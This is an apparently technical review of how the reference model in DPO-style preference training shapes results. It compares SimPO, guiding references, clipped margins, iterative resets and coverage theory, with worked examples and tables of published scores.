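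SimPO has a better record than DPO. Yuan and colleagues found that it scored 3.3 to 6.4 points higher on supervised and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3-8B, but they tried only two values of $\beta$ for DPO. Pan and colleagues tried seven, and SimPO still led by 2.6 points on a supervised Llama 3.2 3B and by 9.9 on a supervised Qwen2.5 7B. In both cases DPO's best $\beta$ was 0.005, the lowest value tried, so a lower one might have narrowed the gap.

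DPO beat SimPO by 2.5 and 0.5 points on the instruction-tuned versions of the same two models. Pan and colleagues suggest that response length explains the reversal. They trained the instruction-tuned models on new pairs built from each model's own responses, which differed in length by 22% to 30% on average, compared with 47% in the original UltraFeedback pairs. SimPO's length normalisation has less to correct when the lengths are similar. If that explanation is right, much of SimPO's lead comes from the normalisation rather than the missing reference model. This also fits the poor result Liu, Liu and Cohan got when they removed the reference term without normalising.

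### Replacing the reference model

A developer can keep the reference term but compute its margins with a stronger model. Liu, Liu and Cohan trained their supervised Mistral 7B and Tulu 2 7B models with two stronger references, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which score 20.55 and 34.40 on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives the best score over five values of $\beta$ for each stronger reference.

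| Reference model | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| The supervised model itself | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

"Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization" concludes that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the model in training. Both Mistral models come from the same pretrained model, and Tulu 2 comes from Llama 2. The evidence is thin, because there are only four combinations of policy and reference, and Tulu's gain with the Llama reference is only 0.7 points. The other results are clearer. The Mistral reference raised the Mistral policy by four points but made Tulu degenerate at every $\beta$ of 0.1 or below, and the strongest reference did not improve the Mistral policy.

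With a suitable stronger reference model, the best $\beta$ was 1, far above the usual best values of 0.01 or 0.02. At $\beta=10$ the Mistral policy still scored 18.74. When $\beta$ is this large, the loss pushes a pair's margin up to the reference model's margin and then almost stops. The labels set the direction of the push, but the reference model determines which pairs get one and how far their margins move. The policy's best score, 20.25, also nearly matches the reference model's 20.55. Much of the gain may therefore come from indirectly copying the stronger model.

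This also suggests why an unsuitable reference does harm. At $\beta=1$, a pair starts with a weight of 0.993 if its reference margin is 5 above the policy's, and 0.007 if it is 5 below. Two models from different families can easily differ by that much because of wording or length, so the weights may depend little on which pairs are worth learning.

Pan and colleagues avoid the need for an outside model. They train the supervised model once with DPO or SimPO, keep the result as a "guiding" reference model, then go back to the original supervised weights and run DPO on the same pairs. The weight on a pair at the start of the second run is

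$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_{\mathrm{guide}}-m_\theta)\big)$$

With $\beta=0.05$, a pair whose margin rose by 40 in the first run starts with a weight of 0.88, and one whose margin fell by 40 starts with 0.12. The second run therefore gives more weight to pairs that the first run learned. Pan and colleagues regard this as better use of the data, because examples that are too hard or that conflict with the rest get less weight. It does not remedy persistent wrong rankings, since a pair that the first run left wrong still has a negative target.

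| Starting model | DPO, usual reference | SimPO | DPO, DPO-tuned reference | DPO, SimPO-tuned reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, supervised | 10.5 | 13.1 | 12.5 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, supervised | 24.8 | 34.7 | 27.4 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 51.7 | 53.3 | 54.6 |

In each row, the three DPO runs start from the same weights and use the same pairs. Changing the reference model from the supervised Qwen model to its SimPO-tuned version raised the score by 12.4 points, although Pan and colleagues also tuned $\beta$ and the learning rate separately for each run. The final policy also beat SimPO, which has no reference term, so training with a well-chosen reference model can work better than training without one.

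The method takes two training runs, so extra computation might explain the gains. Pan and colleagues checked this on the two Llama models by running ordinary DPO for two epochs, which takes the same amount of computation. It scored 11.0 and 35.2, against 12.5 and 39.3 with a DPO-tuned reference. They also split UltraFeedback in half and trained a reference model on each half. The reference trained on the same half as the final model did better than the other, but by only 1.0 and 0.3 points. This is weak support for the idea that the reference helps by carrying information about what a model can learn from those particular pairs.

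Liu, Liu and Cohan had tried almost the same procedure on Mistral 7B a year earlier, with much less success. Their tuned DPO model scored 16.24, and the best policy trained with it as the reference scored 16.75. At the other four values of $\beta$, the new policy scored below the model it used as a reference. Pan and colleagues also report modest gains from DPO-tuned guides, between 1.1 and 3.0 points. Their largest improvements came from SimPO-tuned guides for the supervised models.

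If one better reference helps, several might help more. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct as the policy and seven reference models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared two ways of combining references. One adds up a separate DPO loss for each reference model. The other merges the models' probabilities into a single reference using a weighted harmonic mean:

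$$\tilde\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)=\left(\sum_k\frac{\alpha_k}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}\right)^{-1}$$

The lowest probability dominates a harmonic mean, so the merged margin can differ from that of every individual model. Suppose one model gives the preferred and rejected responses log-probabilities of −100 and −120, a margin of +20, and another gives them −130 and −110, a margin of −20. With equal weights, the mean depends almost entirely on the second model for the preferred response and on the first model for the rejected one, so the merged margin is −10.

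Wu and Echarghaoui proposed four ways to set the weights $\alpha_k$. Two use accuracy or confidence on held-out pairs, and two adapt during training. On SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, all four beat the existing weighting schemes, but six of the seven references, each used alone in ordinary DPO, beat every mixture. The same six beat most mixtures on UltraFeedback. The exception was the sum of separate losses weighted by held-out accuracy, which had a slightly higher average than any single reference. The existing schemes failed to train on UltraFeedback because their gradients became undefined.

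Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the choice of a single reference matters little and that the reference model serves mainly as "a check on grammatical coherence". This conflicts with the large differences that Liu, Liu and Cohan found, but the two experiments measure different things. Wu and Echarghaoui report length-normalised ranking accuracy, not the quality of generated answers, and they trained one very small model on 5,000 pairs. Length normalisation also shrinks the margins. When two models' average margins differ by less than 1, swapping them at $\beta=0.1$ changes a pair's starting weight by at most 0.025, so the choice of reference could have little visible effect.

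### Adjusting the reference margin

Yuan and colleagues call their rule Hybrid-DPO. It replaces every negative reference margin with zero and leaves the others alone:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta-\max\{0,\,m_{\mathrm{ref}}\})\big)$$

On a wrong pair, the weight now stays at or above one half until the ranking is correct, which removes premature satisfaction.

The rule treats votes differently when people disagree. Suppose the reference model favours B over A by a margin of $c$. For a vote in favour of A, the reference margin is $-c$ and the rule raises it to zero. For a vote in favour of B, the reference margin is $+c$ and the rule keeps it. If a share $p$ of people prefer A, the average loss is

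$$-p\log\sigma(\beta m_\theta)-(1-p)\log\sigma\big(-\beta(m_\theta+c)\big)$$

This loss has its minimum at a positive margin, which ranks A first, when $p/(1-p)$ exceeds $2\sigma(\beta c)$. That bound is always below 2, so a two-thirds majority always corrects the ranking, however strongly the reference model disagrees. DPO at $\beta=0.1$ needs 99.3% agreement to overturn a reference margin of −50. The drawback of this loss is that a single mistaken label can also reverse a correct ranking more easily.

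The headline scores for Hybrid-DPO combine the clip with two other changes. The table separates them for a supervised Llama-3-8B.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected |
|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 |
| DPO with clipped margins | 28.8 |
| The same, with a SimPO-tuned reference | 33.2 |
| The same, with a fixed margin of 10 added | 34.7 |
| SimPO | 30.7 |

Clipping accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points gained over DPO, and the better reference accounts for almost as many. With the supervised model as its reference, the clipped loss beats DPO but not SimPO. It beats SimPO only if the developer first trains a SimPO model to use as the reference.

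Yuan and colleagues don't report DPO with the SimPO-tuned reference and no clip, so we can't tell from their results what the clip adds when the reference is already good. Pan and colleagues tested a method close to this, with a SimPO-tuned reference and no clipping, and their supervised Qwen2.5 7B reached 37.2. Yuan and colleagues' full method reached 38.0 on a Qwen2.5 7B model. The training details differ, but the similar scores suggest that the reference may matter more than the clip.

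Premature satisfaction also does not fully explain the clip's 4.5 points. Yuan and colleagues used $\beta=0.01$ in their controlled comparison of the two losses. At that value, a pair with a reference margin of −50 still has a DPO weight of 0.38 when the model begins to rank it correctly, compared with 0.50 under the clip, so DPO's push was never close to vanishing. The clip makes the push on such pairs roughly a quarter to a third stronger throughout training, which could be enough to change the result.

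Yuan and colleagues also tested adding a small supervised term to DPO as an alternative to clipping. The term trains the model to imitate the preferred response, much as ORPO does. It raised the score from 24.3 to 26.1, but ranking accuracy rose only from 55.9% to 56.3%.

Weakening the constraint from the reference model may reduce abilities that a chat benchmark doesn't measure. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 74.8% before preference training, 73.5% after DPO, 71.3% after SimPO and 70.3% after the full Hybrid-DPO method. On Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, the scores in the same order were 77.3%, 76.4%, 72.5% and 73.3%. Yuan and colleagues emphasise the average over six tests, where higher scores on truthfulness and science questions help offset these declines. The Llama results fit the argument for keeping the reference term, but the pattern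 varies between models. On a supervised Mistral 7B, SimPO preserved mathematics better than DPO did.

Yang and colleagues propose adding a margin to the target instead of clipping it. They start from the RLHF objective and add a reward, with strength $\gamma$, for ranking the labelled pairs correctly. This leads to the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\,(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})-\gamma\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

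They prove that a large enough $\gamma$ makes the optimum rank every pair in the data correctly. In the three-response example, the bracket equals $1/0.05+1/0.60$, or about 21.7, and their formula gives a threshold of $\gamma\approx0.051$. Each vote for B gets the same extra margin in B's favour, which the formula leaves out. Including it raises the threshold to about 0.063. With $\gamma=0.25$, as in their experiments, A becomes 56 times as probable as B.

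The formula behaves differently with real responses. For a 200-token response with a probability of about 1 in $10^{60}$, the extra margin would be close to $10^{60}$. Every pair would then keep its full weight throughout training, the reference margin would drop out of the gradient, and nothing would limit the push against rejected responses. Rafailov and colleagues saw a model degenerate under a similar loss. A working version presumably rescales the probabilities, in which case the guarantee would need a new proof. For example, with average per-token probabilities of one half, $\gamma=0.25$ gives an extra margin of 1.

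In their main comparison, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method with the added margin scored 26.57 on AlpacaEval 2, SimPO 25.91 and DPO 25.09. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the scores were 32.6, 30.0 and 28.9, each with a 90% interval of about two points either way. The gain over DPO is therefore small on AlpacaEval 2 and moderate on Arena-Hard. Scores from different papers aren't comparable, because DPO's baseline varies a great deal between them. Yuan and colleagues, for example, report 40.9 for DPO on the same starting model with different preference pairs.

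The added margin made a much bigger difference when the reference model was bad. On the models that Yang and colleagues had deliberately worsened, DPO scored between 15.5 and 17.2, while their loss scored between 24.3 and 27.6. Within each comparison, both methods had the same starting weights, reference model and data, so the gap in scores must come from the loss.

They also tested clipping the reference margin at zero on the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It scored 23.86, and their loss scored 33.97 with a newer judge model. They don't report DPO under the same conditions, so we can't tell whether clipping helped. Yuan and colleagues did find a benefit on this model, where clipping plus a fixed margin, with the usual reference, scored 45.3 and DPO scored 40.9.

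This test bears on Yang and colleagues' own theory. Besides the added margin, they derive a stricter loss that requires every pair to reach a minimum margin $\gamma$, and they present it as the version with the firmest guarantees. Its target is

$$m_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac1\tau\log\left(1+e^{\tau(\gamma-m_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right)=\frac1\tau\log\left(e^{\tau m_{\mathrm{ref}}}+e^{\tau\gamma}\right)$$

where $\tau$ controls smoothness. As $\tau$ grows, this approaches the larger of $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\gamma$. Yuan and colleagues' smoothed version of the clip has exactly the same formula. The two groups thus reached the same loss, one from the gradient and the other from a constrained form of RLHF. Yang and colleagues ran no experiments with the strict version, and the closest thing they did test, the clip at zero, came out ten points behind their added margin.

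Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, leaves the reference margin as it is and uses the reference model in another way. For each prompt, the reference model writes an answer $y_g$ by choosing its most probable token at every step. While the policy still ranks the labelled pair wrongly, training adds a penalty on the probability of that answer:

$$\lambda\,\max(0,-m_\theta)\cdot\left(-\frac{2}{\beta_p}\right)\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta_p}{|y_g|}\log\pi_\theta(y_g\mid x)-\gamma_p\right)$$

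The factor $\max(0,-m_\theta)$ removes the penalty once the ranking is correct, and $\lambda$, $\beta_p$ and $\gamma_p$ are hyperparameters. Sun calls the method DPOP, but it is unrelated to the version of DPO with the same name that Gopalan and colleagues tested.

This penalty can be stronger than DPO's own push. With a policy margin of −30 and a 400-token answer that has an average log-probability of −0.3 per token, Sun's settings for Llama give a downward push of about 0.10 on the answer's total log-probability. DPO's initial push on a pair is 0.05 at $\beta=0.1$. Yet nobody has labelled the answer as bad, and a wrong ranking between two stored responses doesn't show that the reference model's own answer is poor. The policy often ranks a pair wrongly only because the preferred response is longer. Sun acknowledges that some of these answers deserve to be kept.

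On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method scored 46.35 on AlpacaEval 2, ahead of SimPO at 44.01 and DPO at 41.84. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 78.22, against 73.08 for SimPO and 66.90 for DPO. AlphaDPO, which adapts the target margin for each pair, scored 74.90 on Gemma. The reported scores are the best from a search that Sun evaluated on the same benchmark, and the fifth-best setting scored 43.52 on Llama, below SimPO. The form of the penalty also matters, since a token-by-token version scored 41.36, slightly worse than plain DPO. Every version used the gate, so we can't tell from these experiments whether restricting the penalty to wrongly ranked pairs helps.

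### Separating the starting weights from the reference model

The experiments differ in what they hold fixed, and only some of them can say anything about the reference term alone.

| Experiment | Starting weights | Reference margins in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No reference or a prompt-free one (Liu, Liu and Cohan) | Fixed | Varied |
| Guiding references (Pan and colleagues) | Fixed | Varied |
| Single and multiple references (Wu and Echarghaoui) | Fixed | Varied |
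| Clipped margins (Yuan and colleagues) | Fixed | Varied |
| Deliberately worsened models (Yang and colleagues) | Varied | Varied with the starting weights |
| Stronger references for two policies (Liu, Liu and Cohan) | Varied | Varied independently |

Yang and colleagues' worsened models show how hard it is to separate the reference model's effect from that of the starting weights. DPO's poor scores on these models could come from bad reference margins, bad starting weights or both. Their own loss offsets much of the harm from the margins, but its score still fell from 33.97 with the original model to 27.60 with the least damaged one. That run also used a fifth less preference data, so the drop can't be attributed to the starting weights alone.

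The starting weights still matter in methods without a reference term. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, SimPO scored 13.1 when it started from the supervised Llama 3.2 3B and 33.8 when it started from the instruction-tuned version. SimPO has no reference model that could have carried this difference into training. The preference pairs also differed between the two runs, but the models were already 13 points apart before preference training. Removing the reference term also doesn't eliminate wrong rankings, since 45% remained in Yuan and colleagues' SimPO-tuned model. Some of those errors come from response length, because SimPO trains on per-token averages and their measurement used whole responses.

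Liu, Liu and Cohan's experiment with stronger references comes closest to a clean test of the starting weights, although they didn't design it as one. They trained two policies on the same pairs, each with the same two references. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, the supervised Mistral model rose from 7.57 to 20.25, while Tulu 2 fell from 8.50 to 7.85 at its best $\beta$. Since the reference and the labels were the same, the opposite results must come from the models that training started with.

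## Whether fresh samples and updated reference models reduce the dependence

Changing the reference margins alters how hard training pushes on each pair, but the pairs still contain only previously collected responses. Developers can also sample new pairs from the current policy and have a person or a reward model label them, and they can replace the reference model with the current policy as training proceeds. New pairs supply labels for responses that the policy writes, while a new reference model removes the pull towards the old one. Many methods make both changes at once, which obscures the difference between their effects.

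### Coverage

Suppose the starting model gives the best response to a prompt a probability of one in a million. A developer who samples eight responses has about an eight in a million chance of seeing it, and even 10,000 samples would include it only about 1% of the time. Unless it is sampled, nobody can compare it with other responses, so its reward stays unknown whichever loss is used for training. This is a problem of coverage, the extent to which the responses in the data, or those the model can produce, include the responses a good policy would give.

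Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that one small DPO step changes a response's implicit reward in proportion to how often the response appears in the data, multiplied by the gap between its true chance of winning a comparison and the chance the policy implies. A response that never appears gets no update of its own, but its probability can still change through rescaling or shared parameters. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. A good unsampled response may therefore become more likely if it resembles one that won.

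Any particular 200-token text is far rarer than one in a million, so a useful measure has to count all the good answers together. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define response coverage as

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of responses to prompt $x$ with the highest reward. For each prompt, the fraction is the expected number of samples needed to see one of the best responses, so a smaller number means better coverage. If a model spreads 20% of its probability over a million equally good wordings, the figure is 5. In the opening example it is a million.

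Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use a stricter measure to compare DPO with RLHF. They ask for a constant $C$ such that, for every prompt and response,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

Global coverage requires one $C$ to work for every possible policy, including a policy that always gives the rarest response, while local coverage requires this only for policies within a given KL distance of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that offline pairwise methods such as DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee reaching the best policy, but local coverage is enough for RLHF.

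Global coverage is not achievable in practice for text of realistic length, because $C$ would have to exceed one divided by the smallest response probability. Local coverage can also require a very large constant, because a policy at a KL distance of only 1 can raise a response's probability from one in a million to about 9.5%, a 95,000-fold increase. Song and colleagues acknowledge this, and their guarantee is useful only when the local constant is not very large.

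RLHF's advantage in this analysis comes from fresh samples rather than new labels, since its reward model learns from the same fixed pairs as DPO. The samples allow a KL penalty to be measured on the policy's own responses, which stops the policy drifting to responses that the reference model would hardly ever give. DPO has no such check. If the reference model gave C in the three-response example a probability of exactly zero, a policy could give C a probability of one half, have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model and still minimise the DPO loss on A and B.

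Song and colleagues turned this into a method called HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on unlabelled samples from the policy. They report that HyPO had a higher win rate and a smaller KL divergence than DPO on Reddit summaries, and that it also beat DPO on chat benchmarks. The penalty fills the gap in the DPO loss by strengthening the pull towards the reference model, so the trained model depends less on its starting weights and more on the reference.

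They also interpret likelihood displacement more favourably. If both responses in a pair are mediocre and the network generalises well, the probability they lose can go to a better response that isn't in the data. Without shared parameters, DPO can't extrapolate in this way and may wrongly increase the probability of poor responses.

### New pairs with the old reference model

The two changes give four kinds of training, although papers don't use the names consistently.

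| | Fixed reference model | Reference model replaced during training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs | DPO | Trust-region DPO |
| New pairs from the policy | Online DPO | Iterative DPO |

In the three-response example with $\beta=1$, two runs trained on the same fixed pairs from different starting weights ended with probabilities of 0.47 and 0.92 for C. Online DPO would sample C often in both runs, so people would compare it with A and B. If they liked C exactly as much as B, then with enough comparisons and freely adjustable logits, both runs would end with probabilities of about 0.17 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.30 for C.

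New pairs have removed the effect of the starting weights here, but the odds of A against B are still 1:3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a four-to-one vote implies the same reward difference however many times people repeat it. The reference model's odds of 1:12 also remain in the formula for the optimum as long as the reference model stays fixed, regardless of how much fresh data is added.

### Repeated rounds with a reset reference model

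Suppose each round of training reaches its optimum exactly, and the resulting policy becomes the reference model for the next round. Starting from $\pi_0$, the first round gives $\pi_1\propto\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$. The second multiplies by the same factor again, so after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\;e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $\log\pi_0+k\,r/\beta$ plus a constant. The reward term grows with every round while the starting model's term stays the same size, so the starting model's relative contribution shrinks.

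The table shows the odds of the preferred response after repeated rounds with $\beta=1$ and a four-to-one vote, for the pair A and B and for a pair with a starting margin of −20.

| Rounds | Odds, starting from 1:12 | Odds, starting from a margin of −20 | One round with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1:3 | 1:121 million | $\beta=1$ |
| 2 | 4:3 | 1:30 million | $\beta=0.5$ |
| 5 | 85:1 | 1:474,000 | $\beta=0.2$ |
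| 10 | about 87,000:1 | 1:463 | $\beta=0.1$ |
| 15 | about 89 million:1 | 2.2:1 | $\beta=0.067$ |

As the last column shows, $k$ ideal rounds have the same result as one round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. Any advantage of resets over a smaller $\beta$ must therefore come from the path that real training takes. Resets also share the drawback of a smaller $\beta$, since after ten rounds the policy almost never gives a response that one person in five prefers.

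Some of the starting model's influence remains however many rounds are run. People like B and C equally, so the two keep their starting ratio of 12:7. A response with a starting probability of zero also stays at zero. Kim and colleagues prove that DPO has the same limit for responses in its data. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) calls this limit a support barrier. It notes that a KL penalty in the opposite direction would ease the limit, but that developers rarely use one at scale because training becomes unstable.

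A language model gives almost every text some probability above zero, so the practical limit is sampling. If people preferred a response with a one-in-a-million probability to every other response by four to one, ten ideal rounds at $\beta=1$ would make it about as likely as all the others combined. But ideal rounds assume the reward is already known, whereas real rounds have to learn it from samples, which would almost certainly never include that response.

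### Trust-region DPO

The reference model can be updated without collecting new data. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) updates it during training on fixed pairs. The hard update copies the policy into the reference model every $\tau$ steps. The soft update moves the reference model's parameters a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the policy's at every step.

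They update the reference model because the DPO loss flattens as the implicit reward margin grows. If preferred responses have already started to lose probability, training then has trouble reversing the decline. Resetting the reference model makes the policy and reference margins equal again and restores each pair's weight to one half, which also counteracts the premature satisfaction that Yuan and colleagues described. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference margin of −50, the fading weight made correction take about 15 times as long as a constant weight would. Under the same simplified assumptions, resetting the reference model each time the margin rises by 10 reduces this to 1.4 times.

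Gorbatovski and colleagues report that updating the reference model raised Pythia 6.9B's win rates on Reddit summaries by 8.4 points for DPO, 14.3 for IPO and 15 for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. With Llama 3 8B on chat benchmarks, the respective gains were 9.5, 15.1 and 2.3 points. For Pythia 2.8B, judged on 500 responses, the best settings were an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.6 or a hard update every 512 steps.

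Those soft-update settings make the reference model follow the policy surprisingly closely. At $\alpha=0.6$, a reference model updated at every step trails the policy by only a step or two, so every pair keeps a weight near one half. This is close to the unweighted training that made Rafailov and colleagues' summariser repeat single words. Yet the method worked on the same kind of task, which suggests that short runs, low learning rates or the starting weights can provide much of the restraint usually credited to the reference term.

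Other results are more directly relevant to the safeguard argument. Gorbatovski and colleagues scored Pythia 2.8B's responses to 150 provocative prompts for coherence, helpfulness and similar qualities. At the same KL distance from the original supervised model, policies trained with updated references scored higher than those trained with a fixed one. In a small artificial problem, averaged over 100 runs, DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, while the trust-region versions reduced the probability of those sequences. Distance from the starting model is therefore a poor measure of damage by itself, because two policies at the same distance can differ in quality.

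*sDPO* (2024) resets the reference model more slowly. It divides the preference data into portions, trains on one at a time and uses the model from each stage as the reference for the next. It too uses no fresh samples, so both methods can find good responses missing from the data only by generalising.

### Coverage collapse

Fresh samples help only while the policy still produces good responses. Huang and colleagues show that training can stop a policy from producing them, even when the reward is exact and the starting model has good coverage. Their main negative result concerns REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts a policy in proportion to the rewards of its own samples. PPO builds on this algorithm.

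With one free logit per response and no KL penalty, REINFORCE changes each logit at a rate equal to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/6, the second-best has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 1/2, and thousands of bad responses with zero reward share the rest. The average reward is about 0.62. The best response's logit then rises at a rate of 0.064 and the second-best's at 0.14, because the policy samples the second-best three times as often. The average reward goes up, but the best response's probability starts to fall.

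Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the base model's coverage is at most 6, so taking a handful of samples and keeping the best would work well. REINFORCE nonetheless drives the best response's probability close to zero, even with exact gradients. The gradient then nearly vanishes, and the number of steps needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. A KL penalty to the base model doesn't prevent this, because a strong penalty keeps the policy too close to the base model to reach a high reward. A penalty weak enough to permit a high reward acts only after coverage has collapsed.

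Their remedy combines a strong pull with resets. Each round moves the policy a short way from the last one, so the best responses can't lose much probability, and the small improvements add up. If each round comes close enough to its target, the final policy's expected reward falls short of the maximum by at most

$$\frac{\beta\log(2\,\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}})}{T}$$

after $T$ rounds, and on most prompts every policy along the way gives the best responses at least half the probability that the base model did.

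Resets preserve good coverage but can't make up for poor coverage. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=1$, reducing the shortfall to 0.05 takes 50 rounds if the base coverage is 6 and 291 if it is a million. The number of rounds depends little on coverage, but the accuracy required in each round does depend on it, and the number of samples in the guarantees grows at least in proportion to $\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}}$.

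The theory covers versions of PPO and the squared-loss methods behind the Kimi models. The version closest to DPO draws both responses from the current policy $\pi_t$ and minimises

$$\big(\beta(m_\theta-m_t)-[r(x,y)-r(x,y')]\big)^2$$

where $m_\theta$ and $m_t$ are the margins of $y$ over $y'$ under the new policy and $\pi_t$. Online DPO with rewards in place of votes would keep the base model's margin where this loss has $m_t$. Huang and colleagues say that online DPO is therefore prone to the same collapse, because its optimum matches that of the KL-penalised objective in their negative result. That is plausible but unproven, since two losses with the same optimum can follow different paths towards it. The result applies even less directly to ordinary DPO, whose pairs don't depend on what the policy currently writes.

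The only experiment is a small numerical comparison with exact gradients, in which resetting the reference every 100 steps avoided REINFORCE's long plateau. The full guarantees assume that the network's features are frozen and that rewards are a linear function of them. They also take the reward as given, whereas the main argument for a fixed reference model is that learned rewards contain errors. The theory can therefore show that resets make training faster, but not that they are safe. Huang and colleagues add that developers often take only one to four gradient steps per round, fewer than the theory suggests.

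### Oscillation and concentration

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy's own output feeds into later rounds. It mainly analyses IPO, whose optimum depends on how often each response beats one drawn from the data.

Suppose X beats Y 55% of the time and Z 55% of the time, while Y beats Z 95% of the time. X should rank first because it beats both alternatives more often than not. IPO favours X if nearly all the sampled opponents are Y, but it favours Y if nearly all are Z, because Y beats Z far more often than X does. Chen, He and colleagues prove that no single sampling distribution ranks an overall winner first for every set of preferences, but that a suitable one exists for each set. The proofs use a uniform reference model. With any other reference, they concern how much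 each response's probability rises relative to the reference, so a wrong ranking in the reference can survive even when the sampling is ideal.

When preferences do follow Bradley-Terry, IPO keeps the right order under any sampling, but sampling better responses more often can widen the gaps between them. Two good responses with rewards of 2 and 1 beat a poor one with a reward of −3 in 99.3% and 98.2% of comparisons. At $\beta=0.1$, these comparisons multiply the odds of the first good response over the second by only 1.12. Against a response with a reward of 1, the two win 73% and 50% of the time, and the factor is 10. As a policy improves, its samples get better too, so on-policy data make the next policy more concentrated.

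For repeated rounds, Chen, He and colleagues let the reference model be a mixture, $\pi_t^{\rho}\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}^{1-\rho}$, rescaled to sum to 1. With $\rho=0$ the reference is fixed, and with $\rho=1$ it resets fully. A share $\lambda$ of the samples comes from the current policy. The effect of a partial reset is easiest to see with the fixed rewards used earlier. After $k$ ideal rounds,

$$\log\pi_k=\rho^k\log\pi_0+(1-\rho^k)\left[\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}+\frac{r}{\beta(1-\rho)}\right]+\text{constant}$$

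When $\rho$ is below 1, the first policy's influence disappears but the base reference's remains, with an effective $\beta$ of $\beta(1-\rho)$. For example, $\rho=0.9$ and $\beta=1$ give the same policy as a fixed reference model with $\beta=0.1$. When $\rho=1$, the policy moves towards the most preferred response without limit. For IPO's version of these dynamics, Chen, He and colleagues prove that if preferences are consistently ordered, a full reset eventually puts all the probability on the top response, and partial resets come arbitrarily close as $\lambda/(\beta(1-\rho))$ grows.

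Cyclic preferences cause a different failure. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a majority that exceeds one half by $a$. With a uniform base model, the even policy is unstable and the rounds oscillate when

$$\rho^2+\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{a\lambda}{\beta}\right)^2>1$$

With 80% majorities and all samples from the current policy, a fixed reference model does not prevent this once $\beta$ is below about 0.17. If the reference model is fully reset, any share of on-policy samples is enough to cause it. Keeping some fixed data, using a larger $\beta$ and resetting the reference model only partly each make the rounds more stable.

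Chen, He and colleagues simulated these update rules, without training a language model, on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses. They found 4,924 sets of four responses with a strongly consistent order and 118 with cycles. Larger values of $\rho$ and $\lambda/\beta$ increased concentration in the first group and oscillation in the second. They built the preferences by choosing a rating attribute at random for each pair, which creates cycles of its own, so the counts don't measure how common cycles are among real judges.

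### Errors that carry over between rounds

Resetting the reference model each round accumulates mistakes in the labels along with the true preferences. If a reward model overrates a response by 0.5 in every round, the odds of generating it rather than an equally good response grow by a factor of 1.65 in one round at $\beta=1$, and by about 22,000 in twenty. Independent errors partly cancel across rounds, but a consistent bias, such as one toward long answers, keeps growing.

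Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, measured this with Llama 3.2 3B over three rounds of training. The first round used existing pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. In later rounds, the latest policy generated new responses to the training prompts and a reward model labelled the pairs. They randomly flipped some labels in every round. They compared two reference models, the latest policy and a merged model that combined the parameters of all the policies so far using learned weights. The table gives win rates against the supervised model, in percent, after each round.

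| Labels flipped | Last policy as reference | Merged reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2, 62.0, 63.9 | 58.2, 66.1, 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8, 61.5, 59.7 | 56.8, 62.9, 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0, 55.4, 53.2 | 53.0, 57.4, 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6, 50.1, 49.0 | 50.6, 51.3, 50.1 |

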